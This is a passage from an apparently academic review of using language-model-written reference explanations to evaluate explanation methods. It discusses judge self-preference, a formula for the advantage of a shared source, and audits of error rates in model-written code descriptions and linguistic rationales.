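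Mao and colleagues conclude that the automated reviews closely match the manual ones. They base this on the share of GPT-3.5's own explanations that passed all three criteria (76% against 74% on SeVC, and 80% against 72% on DiverseVul). That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the large disagreement about the trained model's accuracy on DiverseVul.

These figures measure favouritism in language models acting as judges, so they can't serve as an estimate for fixed references. A judge can rate an argument as more convincing because it resembles the judge's own, whereas an explanation compared with a fixed reference gains only through the words, reasons and mistakes that the two texts share.

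Researchers could measure the effect for fixed references directly. They would train one explainer, a, on explanations by language model A, and another, b, on explanations by language model B. They would then score both explainers against references from A and references from B:

advantage = [S(a, A) − S(b, A)] − [S(a, B) − S(b, B)]

Here S(a, B) is explainer a's average score against B's references. Suppose a scores 0.50 and b scores 0.40 on A's references, but a scores 0.43 and b scores 0.45 on B's. The advantage from a shared source is then (0.50 − 0.40) − (0.43 − 0.45) = 0.12. If a were simply the better explainer, it would lead by about the same amount on both sets, and the result would be close to zero. The data from MentaLLaMA and from Mao and colleagues don't allow this comparison, because each project trained its explainers on the output of a single language model.

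The problem is smaller for methods such as LIME and SHAP, which never see a language model's explanations. It is more serious for written explanations and for methods that learn from a language model's highlights, such as ExpNet, which learned from Claude's. Using another developer's model as the reference should help, although models trained on much of the same public text may still share tendencies.

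### Errors in the references

Everything so far assumes that the reference is a good explanation of the label. How safe this assumption is depends heavily on the model. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this when they audited model-written explanations of code in *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*. In their system, a language model describes a C or C++ function from seven viewpoints, such as memory access and control flow. A separately trained detector then reads the code and the descriptions and decides whether the function is vulnerable.

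Two reviewers checked 210 descriptions from each language model, all seven for each of 30 functions. One reviewer rated 97.6% of GPT-5.4's descriptions fully correct and the other 99.5%, and both rated the rest partly correct. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, a smaller model, the reviewers rated 58% and 66% fully correct. One reviewer considered 21% of the smaller model's descriptions wrong or made up, while the other put this at 7%. The reviewers gave the same correctness rating in 83% of cases across both models (kappa 0.50), so the smaller model's exact error rate is uncertain, but its descriptions were clearly much less accurate than GPT-5.4's.

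GPT-5.4's result is impressive, but the task suited it. The prompts requested a description of what the code does, barred any verdict on its safety, and required the model to record missing information instead of guessing. A model that writes a reference explanation must also choose which facts justify a label.

The errors hardly affected the detector, whose F1 was at most 0.8 percentage points lower with the smaller model's descriptions than with GPT-5.4's. Trad and colleagues suggest that a partly wrong description can still point to the relevant operations. As with the rejected explanations in Chen and colleagues' study, usefulness to another model is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

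Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, found more errors in rationales from Llama-3.1-70B, an older model. The model had to predict whether a language has a certain feature, such as a particular kind of sound, from data about related and neighbouring languages, and give a rationale of up to two sentences. Five annotators checked 180 of these rationales and on average found that 20.9% contradicted the evidence in the prompt. For Northern Amis, a language of Taiwan, the model called the evidence from the language's other features weak, although the prompt included none. The annotators often disagreed about what counts as a contradiction (kappa 0.42).

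These results suggest that discarding references with an incorrect label, a common way of cleaning them, does little to reduce the share of flawed rationales. A majority of the annotators found a contradiction in 30 of the 180 rationales (17%), but Llama's prediction was right in 26 of those 30 cases. Its accuracy over all 180 cases was about 93%, so discarding the wrong predictions would leave around 167 rationales, of which 26 (about 16%) would be flawed.

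Whether such errors matter depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose a share e of the references is flawed, and method 1 leads method 2 by D on the sound references and by F on the flawed ones. The lead that the researcher sees is:

observed lead = (1 − e)D + eF

If D is 0.05 and e is 0.21, as for Llama's rationales, method 2 comes out ahead only if it leads by more than 0.19 on the flawed references. A lead that large is unlikely if the errors are random, but more likely if method 2 learned from the model that wrote the references, because it may repeat that model's mistakes. At GPT-5.4's average error rate in the audit, 1.4%, method 2 would need a lead of 3.5. Scores run from 0 to 1, so errors about the text can't reverse a gap of 0.05 when they are that rare.

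These are all errors about the text that a careful reader can find, such as a false statement about what the code does or what the evidence supports. Reading the text can't reveal an error about the classifier, such as a reference that leaves out "expensive" when the price classifier relied on that word.

In the code study, for example, the audit showed that GPT-5.4 described the functions correctly, but not which descriptions the detector used. To find out whether the detector depended on the descriptions at all, Trad and colleagues had to run it without them, and its F1 fell from 77.2% to 67.1%. Wang and colleagues regard their rationales only as plausible justifications for the predictions, even though the same model produced both.
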